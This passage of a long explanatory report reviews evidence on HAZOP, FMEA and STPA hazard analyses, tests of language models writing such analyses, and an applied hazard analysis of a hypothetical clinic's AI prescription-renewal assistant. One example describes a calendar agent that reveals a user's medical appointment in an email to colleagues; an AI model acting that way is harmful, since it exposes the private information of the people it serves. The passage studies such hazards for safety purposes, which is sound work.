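The steps on the teams' probability scale were uneven. Going from 2 to 3 meant a tenfold increase, from 1 in 150,000 events to 1 in 15,000, while going from 9 to 10 meant an increase of only half, from 1 in 3 to 1 in 2. Yet the first step raises the risk priority number by 50% and the second by 11%. Multiplying the scores can therefore greatly understate how much more often one rare failure happens than another.

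### Incidents the teams had not listed

Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, compared the two lists with incidents that staff had reported to the trust between January 2006 and January 2009. They found 22 relevant incidents involving the two drugs. Thirteen of these, or 59%, were of types that the teams had listed. Seven of the other nine were omitted doses, and in the remaining two someone had prescribed the drug by the wrong route. (The thesis, which covers the same work, counts 14 out of 23.)

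An incident counted as found if either team had listed that type of failure, so the 59% is the recall of the two lists combined. Neither team's list alone could have a higher recall.

With only 22 incidents, the figure is very uncertain. Chance could plausibly produce 13 listed incidents in a sample of that size if the lists really covered anywhere from roughly 39% to 77% of the incidents that staff report, which is the 95% interval. Even this interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats the incidents as independent, and seven of them were the same kind of mistake.

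The nine missed incidents came from only two missing types of failure. If either team had added one row for omitted doses, the lists would have covered 20 of the 22 incidents, or 91%. Recall also changes if we count types instead of incidents. The charts in Shebl's thesis link the matched incidents to about a dozen listed types of failure, so the lists contained roughly 12 of 14 types, or 86%. This figure is rough because Shebl sometimes matched one incident to several entries. The same two lists therefore have a recall of 59% by incident or about 86% by type. Both figures are defensible, but the first is more useful for estimating how many incidents would come as a surprise, and the second for estimating how many rows are missing.

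The score also depends on how strictly the researcher matches incidents to entries. Team one had listed "wrong route of administration", but as a mistake by the nurse giving the drug rather than the doctor prescribing it. Accepting that entry would raise the score to 15 out of 22, or 68%. Team one had also written that a dose might be "omitted completely", but only as an effect of other failures, such as giving a dose at the wrong time or not recording it. The stricter reading seems right for the omitted dose, since the remedies team one proposed for those failures, such as training nurses and using pumps, would do little for a patient who missed a dose because the ward was short of nurses.

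Surprisingly, the 14 professionals left out a failure as ordinary as an omitted dose. In a HAZOP, they would have found it immediately by applying the guide word NO to "give the drug". The teams had brainstormed failures for each step without a fixed set of prompts, and they may have thought of an omitted dose as the result of other failures rather than a failure in itself.

The incident reports are also an incomplete record of what went wrong. Shebl and colleagues cite one comparison in which hospital reporting systems picked up only about 6% of the harmful events found by a review of patients' records, and another study in which staff reported only 1% of prescribing errors. Omitted doses could be overrepresented if they are easier to notice than other errors, such as miscalculated doses. A listed failure could be real even if no report matches it, so we can't calculate the lists' precision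 from the reports.

All the incidents in the comparison had caused minor harm or none, so the result is weak evidence of whether the teams would have found the failures that kill or permanently injure patients. The study also covered only one process in one trust.

According to the thesis, the teams met in mid-2007, so some of the incidents may already have been in the trust's database, which makes the misses harder to excuse. Shebl and colleagues recommend that teams consult incident reports and audits as well as their own experience. Taylor similarly recommends studying past accidents alongside every HAZOP. A team that consulted incident reports would need to be tested on later incidents, since it would already have seen the earlier ones.

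### What outside reviewers noticed

The researchers also asked 56 professionals to look for gaps in the results. All 56 had been invited to join the teams but had not taken part. Only three replied, all senior doctors. Two found nothing missing, and one of those two called team two's analysis "very comprehensive", although it had no row for omitted doses.

The third reviewer, who had received team one's list, found several gaps in it. For example, it left out checking for a penicillin allergy and recording when staff took a blood sample relative to the last dose. A doctor needs those times to interpret the drug level properly, and the reviewer considered failure to record them the most common failing of all. The reviewer also thought this gap more important than many of team one's entries. Team two had already covered much of it by listing blood taken at the wrong time and inaccurate results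 caused by a missing sample time.

Three replies are far too few to show how well reviewers find omissions. But the two favourable reviews give a reason not to treat an expert's approval as evidence that a list is complete, because it is easier to judge whether plausible entries belong on a list than to think of one that is missing.

### Checking the scores against hospital records

The teams' scores had little relation to the scores staff gave the reported incidents. Shebl found correlations of −0.17 for severity and −0.09 for probability, neither distinguishable from zero. (The 2012 paper gives the correlations as 0.42 and 0.77, but these are the p-values.) The comparison is weak because there were few incidents and the staff who reported them knew how each had turned out, while the teams had to imagine what might happen.

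Shebl therefore collected new data over 26 days in 2008, following patients whose drug levels were outside the recommended range. Team one had estimated that staff would fail to write monitoring instructions on about 1 chart in 15,000. The instructions were missing from 10 of the 68 charts checked, or about 1 in 7. These charts belonged to patients with abnormal results, so the rate might have been lower for other patients, but that could hardly explain a gap this large.

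Since the meetings, the laboratory had also stopped analysing samples in batches, which removed one of the failures both teams had listed, and electronic forms had made several others less likely. An FMEA can therefore go out of date within about a year, even if it was complete when the team wrote it.

Shebl and colleagues still think it is useful for people from different professions to map a process together and discuss what could go wrong. They object to hospitals relying on FMEA alone, and see no need for teams to turn potential failures into numbers. This seems a fair reading of the evidence, because the teams agreed about how the process worked and many of the failures they listed did happen, but their scores gave the trust no sound basis for choosing between those failures.

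### Other tests of FMEA

Later hospital studies support the criticism of the scores, but they don't repeat the comparison of independent lists. *A bi-institutional multi-disciplinary failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA)* (Ahmed, Bossenberger and colleagues, 2021) examined a machine that irradiates a patient's whole body at two American cancer centres. Staff from both centres drew up one list of 87 failures, and each centre then scored it separately. Only six failures were in both centres' top 20. Two random selections of 20 would share between four and five on average, so the agreement was barely better than chance.

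Ahmed and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to differences in how the centres operate. For example, one centre measured the radiation dose on every patient during treatment, while the other had stopped doing so and could therefore miss a mistake that the first would notice. Profession also mattered, as the doctors' and radiation therapists' scores were much closer to each other than to the physicists' scores.

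Individual judgements can vary just as widely within one hospital. In *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*, staff at a British centre separately scored 34 possible failures in lung radiotherapy that a facilitator had listed. For half of the failures, their scores on at least one of the ten-point scales differed by more than five points. They then met to agree on final scores, which on their own would not show the original disagreement. While doing this, they also removed two failures from the list and added four.

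The most recent hospital study is more favourable. *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis* (Färlin‐Helin, Narsakka and colleagues, 2026) concludes that FMEA is suitable for the Finnish children's department where it was tested. Teams there analysed eight processes, such as introducing a new patient record system, and listed 59 failures and 52 corrective actions. The study shows that busy staff can complete an FMEA in two to four hours, although seven other proposed analyses never took place because the participants were too busy. It doesn't show whether a second team would have found the same failures, because only one team analysed each process, and its members agreed on every score together.

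*Investigation of Human Subjectivity during Failure Mode Effects Analysis (FMEA)* (Banghart, 2016) asked people to judge the severity of failures in aircraft systems. For two of the three systems, Banghart supplied failure and accident data that were irrelevant to the task. The participants could not reliably tell which information mattered, and more information seemed to make their judgements less cautious, whatever its quality. Experience made no difference. Banghart describes the reliability of FMEA as largely unknown. The experiment doesn't test how well people find failures, because it gave participants the failures to judge.

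The evidence on FMEA in the chemical industry is limited. Suokas and Pyy's 55% figure for Finnish process plants combines results from FMEA and three other methods, and it doesn't come from comparing separate teams.

The hospital figures may not apply to a chemical plant. An engineer who analyses equipment can start from a parts list, so two teams should at least both have rows for the cooling-water pump. The hospital teams had to decide for themselves which of the many things people do on a ward to list. Agreement might therefore be higher for machinery than the 20% in Shebl's study, and lower for the maintenance and operating procedures around it.

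## Language models writing a HAZOP from a plant diagram

The first HAZOP tools to use language models could not read a plant's drawings. Jamieson's *AI's Journey to Becoming the Best Process Safety Engineer in the Room* describes one that his consultancy, Salus Technical, created in five days. The user typed in the equipment, chemicals and operating conditions of one section of a plant, and the tool returned past incidents, questions for the meeting and a partly completed worksheet. Users said that typing in every piece of equipment was the biggest obstacle. The tool also produced an occasional failure mode that was not credible, however much the engineers refined their instructions. *Evaluation of AI-assisted HAZOP Software Tools* (Elhosary, Moselhi and Bucur, 2024) covers 18 HAZOP programs, of which only two used AI, including Salus's. The other 16 offered templates or libraries of standard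 entries.

Later models accept images as well as text, so an engineer can upload the drawing. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, tested how well this works without human help. They gave GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama and Gemini the same prompt and the same piping and instrumentation diagram, which shows a plant's vessels, pipes, valves and instruments. They then compared the models' worksheets, which ran to dozens of pages, with one that experts had prepared.

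All four models scored above 86% for similarity to the experts' worksheet. But only 19% to 37% of the scenarios they wrote were semantically valid, meaning roughly that the cause, the deviation and the consequence made sense together. A company that saw only the similarity scores would badly misjudge the worksheets.

### What text similarity measures

The 86% is an F1 score. It combines the share of the model's text that has a match in the experts' worksheet (P) with the share of the experts' text that has a match in the model's (R). The formula is 2PR/(P + R), which is high only when both shares are high. The simplest way to match text is to count identical words.

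Suppose the experts wrote this about the reactor in the earlier example: "The cooling water valve fails closed, so the flow of water stops and the reactor temperature rises." Two models might produce the following.

| Model's sentence | Words shared with the experts' 17 | F1 | Physically correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cooling water valve fails open, so the flow of water stops and the reactor temperature rises. | 16 | 94% | No |
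| The coolant supply valve jams shut and the vessel overheats. | 4 | 30% | Yes |

The first sentence is nearly identical to the experts' sentence but describes something impossible, because an open valve lets the water through. The second describes the same event as the experts' sentence in different words and gets a much lower score.

More sophisticated measures compare words by the contexts in which they usually appear, so they can match "coolant" with "cooling water". They would score the second sentence more fairly but be less useful for catching the error in the first, since people write "open" and "closed" in much the same contexts.

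HAZOP worksheets are especially prone to this problem because so much of their text comes from the diagram and the method. Any two worksheets for the same diagram will share equipment names, guide words and stock phrases such as "high-temperature alarm". A model can therefore score well on similarity even if it attaches the wrong causes to the deviations. To interpret a score of 86%, we would need to know how a deliberately bad worksheet would score, such as the experts' worksheet with its causes shuffled among the rows.

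The validity score is much more informative because a reviewer has to consider the claims about the plant in each scenario. It is also harder to produce because someone who understands the process has to read every row.

### Precision without recall

The 19% to 37% figure measures precision, not recall, because it is a share of what the models wrote. The study's abstract doesn't report how many of the experts' scenarios the models missed.

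The other figures don't show what share of the experts' scenarios the models found. Gemini wrote the most scenarios, averaging 34.3 per worksheet, and about 7 to 13 of those were valid if its validity was within the reported range. If the experts had listed 15 scenarios for a worksheet, Gemini might have found most of them, but if they had listed 60, it would have missed at least 47. Some of its valid scenarios may also be ones the experts overlooked.

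The two hospital teams in Shebl's study shared only about a third of their entries, so a second group of engineers would probably not have reproduced the experts' worksheet either. Scoring such a group against that worksheet, as the models were scored, would show how much of the models' shortfall comes from ordinary differences between analysts.

Lee and colleagues also looked at the safeguards the models proposed. Gemini proposed the most, at 1.79 per deviation. The models heavily favoured procedural measures over equipment. For the loss of cooling water, a procedural safeguard might be an instruction to check the temperature every hour, while an engineer might prefer a trip that shuts off the catalyst automatically. Language models may produce so many instructions like this because they fit almost any row of a worksheet.

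Two other HAZOP tests leave recall just as uncertain. Fulford, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025), in *AI-assisted HAZOP*, studied a portable unit that produces drinking water. They split the work into several prompts, included examples of good entries and asked the model to reason step by step. Experts on the system then reviewed the results for coverage, accuracy and usefulness. The researchers see a role for language models in the early stages of hazard identification, but advise caution. It is good that the review included coverage, but that check depends on the reviewers noticing what is missing.

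Liang and Sin (2026), at the Technical University of Denmark, built a workflow that writes about 200 HAZOP worksheet rows in 20 minutes. *Benchmarking Large Language Model Workflows for Efficient HAZOP Study Generation* compares different models and ways of dividing up the work, and includes a qualitative assessment by experts. Liang and Sin did not score the rows against an industrial HAZOP because few are available to researchers, and this shortage of reference lists affects the whole field.

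### Language models doing STPA

Researchers testing system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), the method that looks for unsafe commands, have more often had a human list to compare with. In *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023) used two published analyses by human experts, one of a car's automatic emergency brake and the other of a system that adjusts customers' electricity use to the available supply.

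The researchers first gave ChatGPT the names of the system and the method and had it do the whole analysis at once. It missed some of the unsafe control actions the experts had listed but found others they had not. When the researchers asked for one step at a time, ChatGPT found all the experts' entries and added others. It found the most when human analysts studied each answer and used their own knowledge to write the next question, but this also took the most time and skill.

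Full recall of the experts' lists is encouraging, but those lists were fairly easy to match. For the command to apply the brakes, the experts had four entries: no command, a command when there is no risk of collision, a command that comes too late, and braking for too long or too short a time. These closely follow the four types of unsafe control action that every STPA analyst is supposed to consider. The published analyses may also have been in ChatGPT's training data. The experiment is better evidence that dividing the work into steps helps than that the resulting lists are complete.

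Qi and colleagues also tested how the wording of the prompt affects the results. They took 38 control actions from the electricity system and asked ChatGPT about each in three ways: with a plain question, with general advice such as telling it to act as a safety expert, and with a template that spelled out the elements of an unsafe control action. The template raised the share of correct entries by about nine percentage points over the plain question. But it produced 1.5 fewer correct entries per control action than the general advice, a difference that was barely statistically significant. An engineer who tunes a prompt until the output contains few errors may therefore miss real hazards without noticing.

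Other trials went worse. In *Using ChatGPT for STPA* (2024), a user gave ChatGPT the *STPA Handbook* and asked for the losses and hazards of a telecommunications satellite. None of ChatGPT's suggestions complied with the handbook, which requires states of the whole system. It instead offered component failures, such as a malfunction of the thermal control system.

Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025) had ChatGPT and Gemini carry out STPA on their own in *Large language models powered system safety assessment*. They also tried the Functional Resonance Analysis Method, which examines how ordinary variations in people's work can combine to cause an accident. ChatGPT's answers were generally more comprehensive than Gemini's, but neither model applied systems thinking or followed up properly on its earlier outputs. Following up matters because each step of STPA depends on the one before. If a model identifies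 a cleaning program that can hold the water valve shut but leaves it out when listing unsafe commands, the later steps will miss the hazard.

*Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multi-Sensor Physical Hazard Assessment* (Iqbal, 2026) also found trouble with interactions, in a related task. It tested five models, including ChatGPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on sensor readings in 60 scenarios. The models were almost always right when a single reading passed its safety limit, scoring from 0.975 to 1, but they gave no precautionary warning when several readings were high at once and each was below its own limit. Whether a warning is appropriate depends on the plant, but a reactor with temperature and pressure both just under their limits could well be close to a runaway. Although the models were interpreting readings rather than listing hazards, the result suggests that a model may share the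 weakness of HAZOP teams that consider one failure at a time.

Estimates of precision in STPA are higher than Lee and colleagues' figures for HAZOP. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) reports that experts in a study by Charalampidou and colleagues checked unsafe control actions written by ChatGPT-4 and found that about half needed correction. It also reports that Diemert and Weber found useful information in 64% of a language model's hazard analysis responses. These second-hand figures call for some caution because the paper credits Lee and colleagues' 19% to 37% to another group.

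The criteria also differ. A response can contain something useful but be partly wrong, and an entry that needs correction can still identify a real hazard. If reviewers judged one worksheet by all three standards, they would probably find more useful entries than fully correct ones. The figures therefore can't show whether language models are better at STPA than at HAZOP.

### What changes between runs

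Because a language model's answers vary, an obvious way to find more hazards is to ask several times and merge the lists. Chen and Fleming (2026), in *Toward Faithful and Complete Answer Construction from a Single Document*, measured how much this helps with an early step of STPA, which is to find the sensors, controllers and actuators in a description of a system. (An actuator is a part that carries out a command, such as a motor that opens a valve.)

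One study used 100 patents and several models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7. Each query asked for the complete list of components in different words. One query found 65.6% of the components on average, while the merged answers to four queries contained 92.1%. The second query brought the largest gain, and the improvement then levelled off.

Chen and Fleming assume in their theoretical argument that the queries are independent. If each query has a probability p of finding a component, then at least one of n independent queries finds it with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.656 and n = 4, the queries would find 98.6% of the components and miss 1.4%. The real queries missed 7.9%, more than five times as many. Some components were evidently hard to find however the researchers worded the question, so the queries tended to miss the same ones.

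Hazards are likely to be harder than components in this respect, because the patent mentioned all the components, while many hazards depend on facts that the description leaves out. Merging also collects the false entries from every run. To remove them, Chen and Fleming asked the model several further questions about each candidate and kept only the candidates that won a majority vote.

Variation between runs is hard to measure because someone has to decide when two entries describe the same hazard. Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, when they built an STPA tool and used it with models from five vendors. The tool originally compared entries by their identifiers, so it reported total disagreement between models that had only given the same controller different names.

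They replaced this with a comparison of words. The tool removes common words such as "the", then divides the number of words two entries share by the number of distinct words across both. It can pair the entries if the result is above 0.4. A further check compared meanings and found between 43 and 61 percentage points more matches for most kinds of entry. The choice of rule could therefore determine whether two lists look largely different or largely the same.

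The rule based on meaning could easily pair "valve fails open" with "valve fails closed", which are different failures with different consequences. Tetteh and colleagues sensibly treat its result as an upper bound. It is most reliable for an engineer to match the entries by hand, as Shebl did for the two hospital lists, but this takes a long time when a tool produces 45 to 183 unsafe control actions per system.

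In an early experiment by Tetteh and colleagues, stronger safety instructions seemed to make the tool raise all the principles it was supposed to. The improvement disappeared when they repeated the test with the randomness controlled. A company that compares two prompts by running each once could also mistake chance variation for an improvement.

There is still little direct evidence about repeated HAZOPs by the same model. *From Hallucinations to Hazards*, which Siddique also summarises, found significant variability between categories of hazard rather than between runs. It would be more useful to run one model ten times on the same diagram and have engineers match the scenarios across runs and check whether each is valid. If most of the valid scenarios appeared in every run, further runs would add little. If many appeared in only one or two, a company that relied on a single run would miss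 hazards the model could have found.

### Tests of newer models

The low validity that Lee and colleagues found may no longer apply, because GPT-4o dates from 2024 and its developer has since released several more capable generations of models. Researchers have tested some 2026 models on safety analysis, but not yet by giving them a plant diagram and comparing the result with an expert HAZOP.

In the largest of these tests, *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected 3,000 cases from real car-safety projects and used 1,000 of them to test nine models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Every case involves the same malfunction, in which the car produces drive force that nobody asked for. The model received the malfunction and the driving situation, such as the road layout, the weather, the speeds and the distance to other vehicles, and had to describe the resulting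 accident, say who was at risk and rate the risk. The test therefore doesn't measure whether a model would realise that the malfunction could happen, which is the step that matters most for completeness.

Most of the models scored above 0.9 out of 1 at identifying who was at risk, but none scored above 0.20 at describing how the accident would unfold. Wu and colleagues found that the models often left out details that affect the danger, such as a bend, a slippery surface or poor visibility. Another language model judged the outputs, and its scores agreed closely with those of certified engineers on a sample of 180.

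One of their examples resembles the valve sentences above. The engineers described a car that produces unexpected drive force on a downhill road and hits a vehicle 33 metres ahead. The model's output described a car that accelerates on a straight road and hits the vehicle ahead. The sentences are similar, but the model's omits the slope and the distance, which affect whether the driver has time to stop. The scenario printed with the example gives the distance but doesn't mention a slope. If the model received only that scenario, it had no information about the slope, and the low scores may partly reflect details that only the engineers had.

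The models also had difficulty rating the risk. The car industry's safety standard, ISO 26262, rates each hazard by how often the situation arises, how badly people could be hurt and how easily the driver could avoid the harm. The rating is a level from A to D, or QM for hazards that need only ordinary quality management. The best model scored 0.261 on an F1 measure that gives each level equal weight. A few simple rules, such as assigning the highest severity whenever a pedestrian or cyclist is involved, scored 0.171 and beat five of the 18 combinations of model and prompt.

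Asking the models to write out their reasoning first made the most dangerous kind of error more common. Among cases the engineers had rated A, B or C, the share the models wrongly rated QM rose from 14.9% to 41.0%.

Some of the disagreement may come from the ratings themselves. Two engineers reviewed each case and agreed about 90% of the time, but they were checking existing ratings rather than producing their own. The hospital teams' separate scores differed widely, so a second team of car engineers working independently might score well below 100% on this test.

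Multiple-choice tests avoid this problem, but they include the right answer among the options. *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Safety Risks in Scientific Labs* describes a test with 765 multiple-choice questions and 404 realistic laboratory scenarios, and concludes that current models are far from reliable enough for safe laboratory work. A model could recognise every hazard in a multiple-choice test and still fail to list the same hazards when given only a drawing.

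*ChemE-as-Code* (Schweidtmann, 2026) comes closer to the whole job. In the paper, AI agents (language models that can use software and edit files over many steps) designed an ammonia plant from a written task. They produced simulations, piping diagrams, equipment data and a HAZOP with 16 sections, 67 deviations and 72 scenarios. The design sessions for the whole package cost $224 in model fees.

No HAZOP team has reviewed the study, so its precision and recall are unknown, but 72 scenarios seems low. That is barely more than one per deviation, whereas the NO flow entry for a single cooling-water line in the earlier example had three causes. The human team that studied MacGregor's coker listed 688 causes for part of one refinery unit. An early design has less detail to analyse, which may explain some of the difference. The agents also analysed a plant that agents had designed, so a misunderstanding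 about the chemistry could have affected both the drawings and the HAZOP.

### Guide words, speed and records

Language models have a clear advantage in the repetitive part of a HAZOP. A program can go through every section of a plant, combine each parameter with each guide word, and send the model a separate request for every combination. A plant with 20 sections and 12 combinations per section needs 240 requests. The last request gets the same attention as the first, whereas a human team may be tired by then.

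The software around the model has to impose this order. Fraunhofer IKS, a German research institute, warns that simply asking a model to list hazards often produces output that is inconsistently structured, hard to trace to the information supplied and hard to review. In the institute's own tool, the model performs only particular steps, and engineers check the results at fixed points.

Tetteh and colleagues' STPA tool uses such a structure. The model first lists the controllers and the commands each can give. The software then creates four empty slots for each command, one for each type of unsafe control action. The model has to fill every slot with an unsafe action or a reason why none applies. For the reactor, the four commands to open and close the water and catalyst valves would produce 16 slots.

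This makes the table complete, but only for the commands on the model's first list. Suppose the model overlooks the cleaning program, which can hold the water valve shut and release it. The software would then never create the eight slots for those two commands, and the other 16 would still all be full. A HAZOP program would likewise miss the scenarios for a pipe if the model misread the diagram and left the pipe out. An engineer should therefore check the list of sections or controllers before anyone reads the hazards, since one omission there can remove a whole group of scenarios.

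Language models also write HAZOPs quickly and cheaply. Liang and Sin's workflow produces a row about every six seconds, and in Lee and colleagues' test, Llama's worksheets cost 1.1 cents each. At that price, a company can afford to analyse several versions of a design, or to repeat the analysis after every change instead of every five years.

Checking the rows takes much longer than writing them. A team that spends three minutes on each of 200 rows needs ten hours, or two to three half-day sessions. At the best validity rate in Lee and colleagues' test, about 126 of those rows would be invalid, so the team would spend most of its time rejecting entries. Newer models may well do better, but the time saved depends much more on the share of rows that are valid than on how fast the model writes them.

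Software can also keep better records than many HAZOP teams, which write down only the deviations that need attention. Tetteh and colleagues' tool keeps the model's reason for every slot it marked as not applicable. It also records the model, the settings and a digital fingerprint of the system description, so another engineer can repeat the run or find out what has changed.

Schweidtmann's system extends this to design changes. It keeps the drawings, equipment lists, simulations and HAZOP as linked files, and when someone changes a file, automated checks report which results are out of date. For example, if an engineer raises the plant's capacity by 20%, the checks can flag the parts of the HAZOP that relied on the old flow rates. This could help with the uncontrolled design changes that Feltoe warns about.

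Schweidtmann tested the checks by planting faults in the files. The checks found only the faults that their rules covered. A rule can detect a HAZOP entry for a pump that is no longer on the drawing, but not a missing entry for a reaction that none of the files describe.

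## Applying hazard analysis to an AI deployment

A HAZOP team starts from drawings that show every pipe and valve. No such drawing exists for an AI deployment, so the analysts must describe the system themselves before they can look for hazards. For example, a hypothetical clinic might use an AI assistant to handle requests for repeat prescriptions. AI systems already do this work. *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) describes a pilot in which an AI agent from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as diabetes and depression. Physicians review its output for the first 250 patients.

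In the first five months, the agent recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. Without the review, the agent would have renewed prescriptions against a physician's judgement in about 6 or 7 of every 100 cases. The sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, so this rate is only a rough guide.

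### The assistant's control structure

A patient of the imaginary clinic writes a message in its app. The assistant, a language model connected to the clinic's software, reads the message and looks up the patient's medicines, allergies, test results and last appointment. It then drafts a reply and a renewal for the pharmacy. If the drug is on an approved list, the patient has seen a doctor in the past year, and the message contains only a refill request, the assistant sends both without anyone's approval. Otherwise the drafts go into a queue, where a prescribing nurse approves, edits or rejects them.

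In an STPA control structure, the clinic's medical director is at the top. The director chooses which drugs are on the approved list, can turn off automatic sending, and receives a monthly count of renewals and complaints. The software vendor controls the model and its instructions, and receives error logs. The nurse decides what happens to each draft in the queue, and sees the draft next to a short summary of the patient's record. The assistant has three commands: send the reply, send the renewal, or pass the message to the nurse. Its feedback is the patient's message, the record, and a receipt from the pharmacy.

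Drawing this already exposes two weak points. The nurse checks the assistant's draft against a summary that the assistant also wrote, so a fact the assistant overlooks could be missing from both. And the monthly count of complaints that the director sees leaves out any patient who is taking the wrong dose and hasn't noticed.

### How the assistant differs from a plant

Engineers can break a power grid into generators, transformers and lines and combine their known failure rates. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* that modern AI models don't divide up this way. No identifiable part of the clinic's model is dedicated to detecting side effects, so an analyst can't write a row for that part's failure.

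The inputs are also more open-ended than those of a water line, since a patient can write anything, about anyone's medicine. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) say in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that nuclear and aerospace engineers can specify and bound the failure modes of their systems, while developers of the most advanced AI systems can't.

*ARGOS* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem for household robots. Hazard analysis for machines usually starts from a fixed list of functions, but no such list exists for a robot that takes instructions in ordinary language. In one example, a robot is carrying hot soup when a child runs in front of it. An emergency stop avoids the collision but spills the soup on the child. An analyst who considered carrying and stopping separately could easily find both safe. The paper's tool attaches physical properties to the things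 an instruction mentions, such as a child's unpredictable movement, and has a language model work out how they could interact. It turned 48 starting scenarios into 365 hazard scenarios, though this count doesn't show how many hazards it missed.

A model's behaviour can also change suddenly. Wisakanto and colleagues note that new releases and further training can change a model's decision rules. If the vendor replaced the clinic's model yesterday, the last six months of good replies came from a model the clinic no longer uses. Plants change too, as the reviewers at Fawley found with their tower alarms, but rarely this completely without anyone on site noticing.

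An AI deployment can cause harm even when every part works as intended. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes a calendar agent with three tools, which list events, change them and send emails. A user adds an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, which clashes with a work meeting. All three tools work as intended, but the agent moves the meeting and reveals what the appointment is for in its email to colleagues.

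Doshi and colleagues adapted the steps of STPA to find such hazards. They listed the people affected and what each values, then turned each value into a loss, so that privacy became "private information leaks". They used these losses to derive rules for software outside the agent to enforce, such as one that blocks private event details from emails to people who aren't attending. When they formally checked a simplified model, they found a leak without the rules and none with them. This check can't show whether they missed any rules the agent needs.

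People also adapt to the system. Doshi and colleagues warn that frequent requests for confirmation make users approve them out of habit. A patient who waited three days for a refill after mentioning dizziness, then got the next one in a minute without mentioning it, may learn not to report dizziness.

### HAZOP, FMEA and STPA on the assistant

For a HAZOP, the team can treat each flow of information like a pipe and apply the usual guide words to it.

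| Deviation | Cause | Consequence | Existing safeguard | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NO record | Record system times out and the assistant drafts from the message alone | Renews a drug that a doctor has stopped | Nurse reviews draft | Vendor to block drafts until the record loads |
| PART OF record | Assistant sees the medicines list but not doctors' notes | Misses a note to lower the dose | None | Vendor to add access to notes |
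| LESS recent test results | Last kidney test is two years old | Dose is now too high for the patient | None | Director to set a maximum age for each test |
| MORE renewals | Patient and pharmacy both request the same sedative | Patient gets a double supply | Nurse reviews draft | Vendor to check for recent renewals |
| AS WELL AS a refill request | Patient asks for more naproxen and mentions black stools | Nobody responds to a sign of stomach bleeding | Assistant passes symptoms to nurse | Vendor to add a separate check for symptoms |
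| REVERSE advice | Assistant misreads an instruction to stop a drug | Reply tells the patient to keep taking it | Nurse reviews draft | Vendor to compare replies with the medicines list |
| OTHER THAN the right patient | Mother uses her own account to request her son's epilepsy medicine | Assistant checks the wrong allergies and dose | Nurse reviews draft | Vendor to ask who the medicine is for |

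A team testing ordinary refill requests would be most likely to miss the AS WELL AS entry. Overlooking the black stools creates the hazard and also bypasses the safeguard, because the assistant then concludes that the message contains only a refill request and sends the renewal without nurse review.

The PART OF entry has counterparts in real deployments. *Use of a Medical Communication Framework* examines replies to patients drafted by a model that had access to their medications but not their clinic notes. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considers whether Doctronic's pilot should depend on access to the patient's existing record from an in-person provider. It compares the benefits of access with the information, also partial, that clinicians normally have when they renew a prescription.

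An FMEA of the same system might include this row.

| Component | Failure mode | Effect | Detection | System response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Link to the record system | Returns yesterday's saved copy of the medicines list | Assistant renews a drug that the doctor stopped this morning | None, because the list looks normal | Pharmacy receives the renewal |

The HAZOP team considered a link that returned nothing. The FMEA analyst has to list the ways the link can fail, and so is more likely to think of a link that returns plausible but outdated information. FMEA is much less useful for the model itself, because a row such as "model writes a wrong reply" covers thousands of different mistakes and the analyst has no smaller components to examine.

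With STPA, the analyst might write these two unsafe control actions:

- The assistant sends a renewal while a doctor is changing the dose of the same drug.
- The medical director leaves automatic sending on after the vendor replaces the model and before anyone has tested the new one.

For the renewal, suppose a doctor decides at ten o'clock to halve a patient's dose but, like many doctors, doesn't finish the notes until evening. The patient requests a refill at noon. The record system returns the dose it has on file, the assistant follows its rules, and the pharmacy dispenses the old dose. For the model change, the vendor's notice might go to the clinic's IT contractor, so the director still believes the old model is running. As with the reactor's cleaning cycle, an FMEA would have no row for either event. A good HAZOP team could think of both, but the guide words above wouldn't lead it to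 the director's decisions unless someone had included those decisions as a section to study.

### What the description left out

Suppose the queue also has an "approve all" button. The analysts worked from the vendor's documents, which say that a nurse approves, edits or rejects each draft. The clinic gets 80 drafts a day, and reading one properly takes 90 seconds, so reading them all properly takes two hours, but the nurses have only half an hour. After a few weeks of good drafts, they start pressing the button at the end of each shift.

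None of the three analyses contains this hazard. The HAZOP relies on the nurse's review in four of its seven entries, and all four are now largely unprotected. An FMEA analyst would probably list the nurse as the means of detecting many of the model's errors. An STPA analyst might well write "the nurse approves an unsafe draft", but would probably explain it as an occasional lapse and recommend better training. The worksheets look as complete as before. Similarly, at the heavy-oil facility that MacGregor studied, five causes were known only to people at the site and could not be inferred from the drawings.

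The analysts could have found the habit by spending an afternoon beside the nurses or by calculating how much time they had for each draft. The approval log would help too. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies from 2023 to 2025. It reports that staff in real clinics made little use of the drafts and nearly always needed to edit them before sending. Current models may need fewer edits, but if the log shows nurses approving almost every draft unchanged, with only seconds between approvals, someone should still go and watch them work.

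### STPA on an AI company's research agent

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applied the method to a more powerful and less predictable system. The leading AI companies' safety frameworks mention workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasting as ways of identifying hazards, but according to Mylius, none of the frameworks describes a systematic method.

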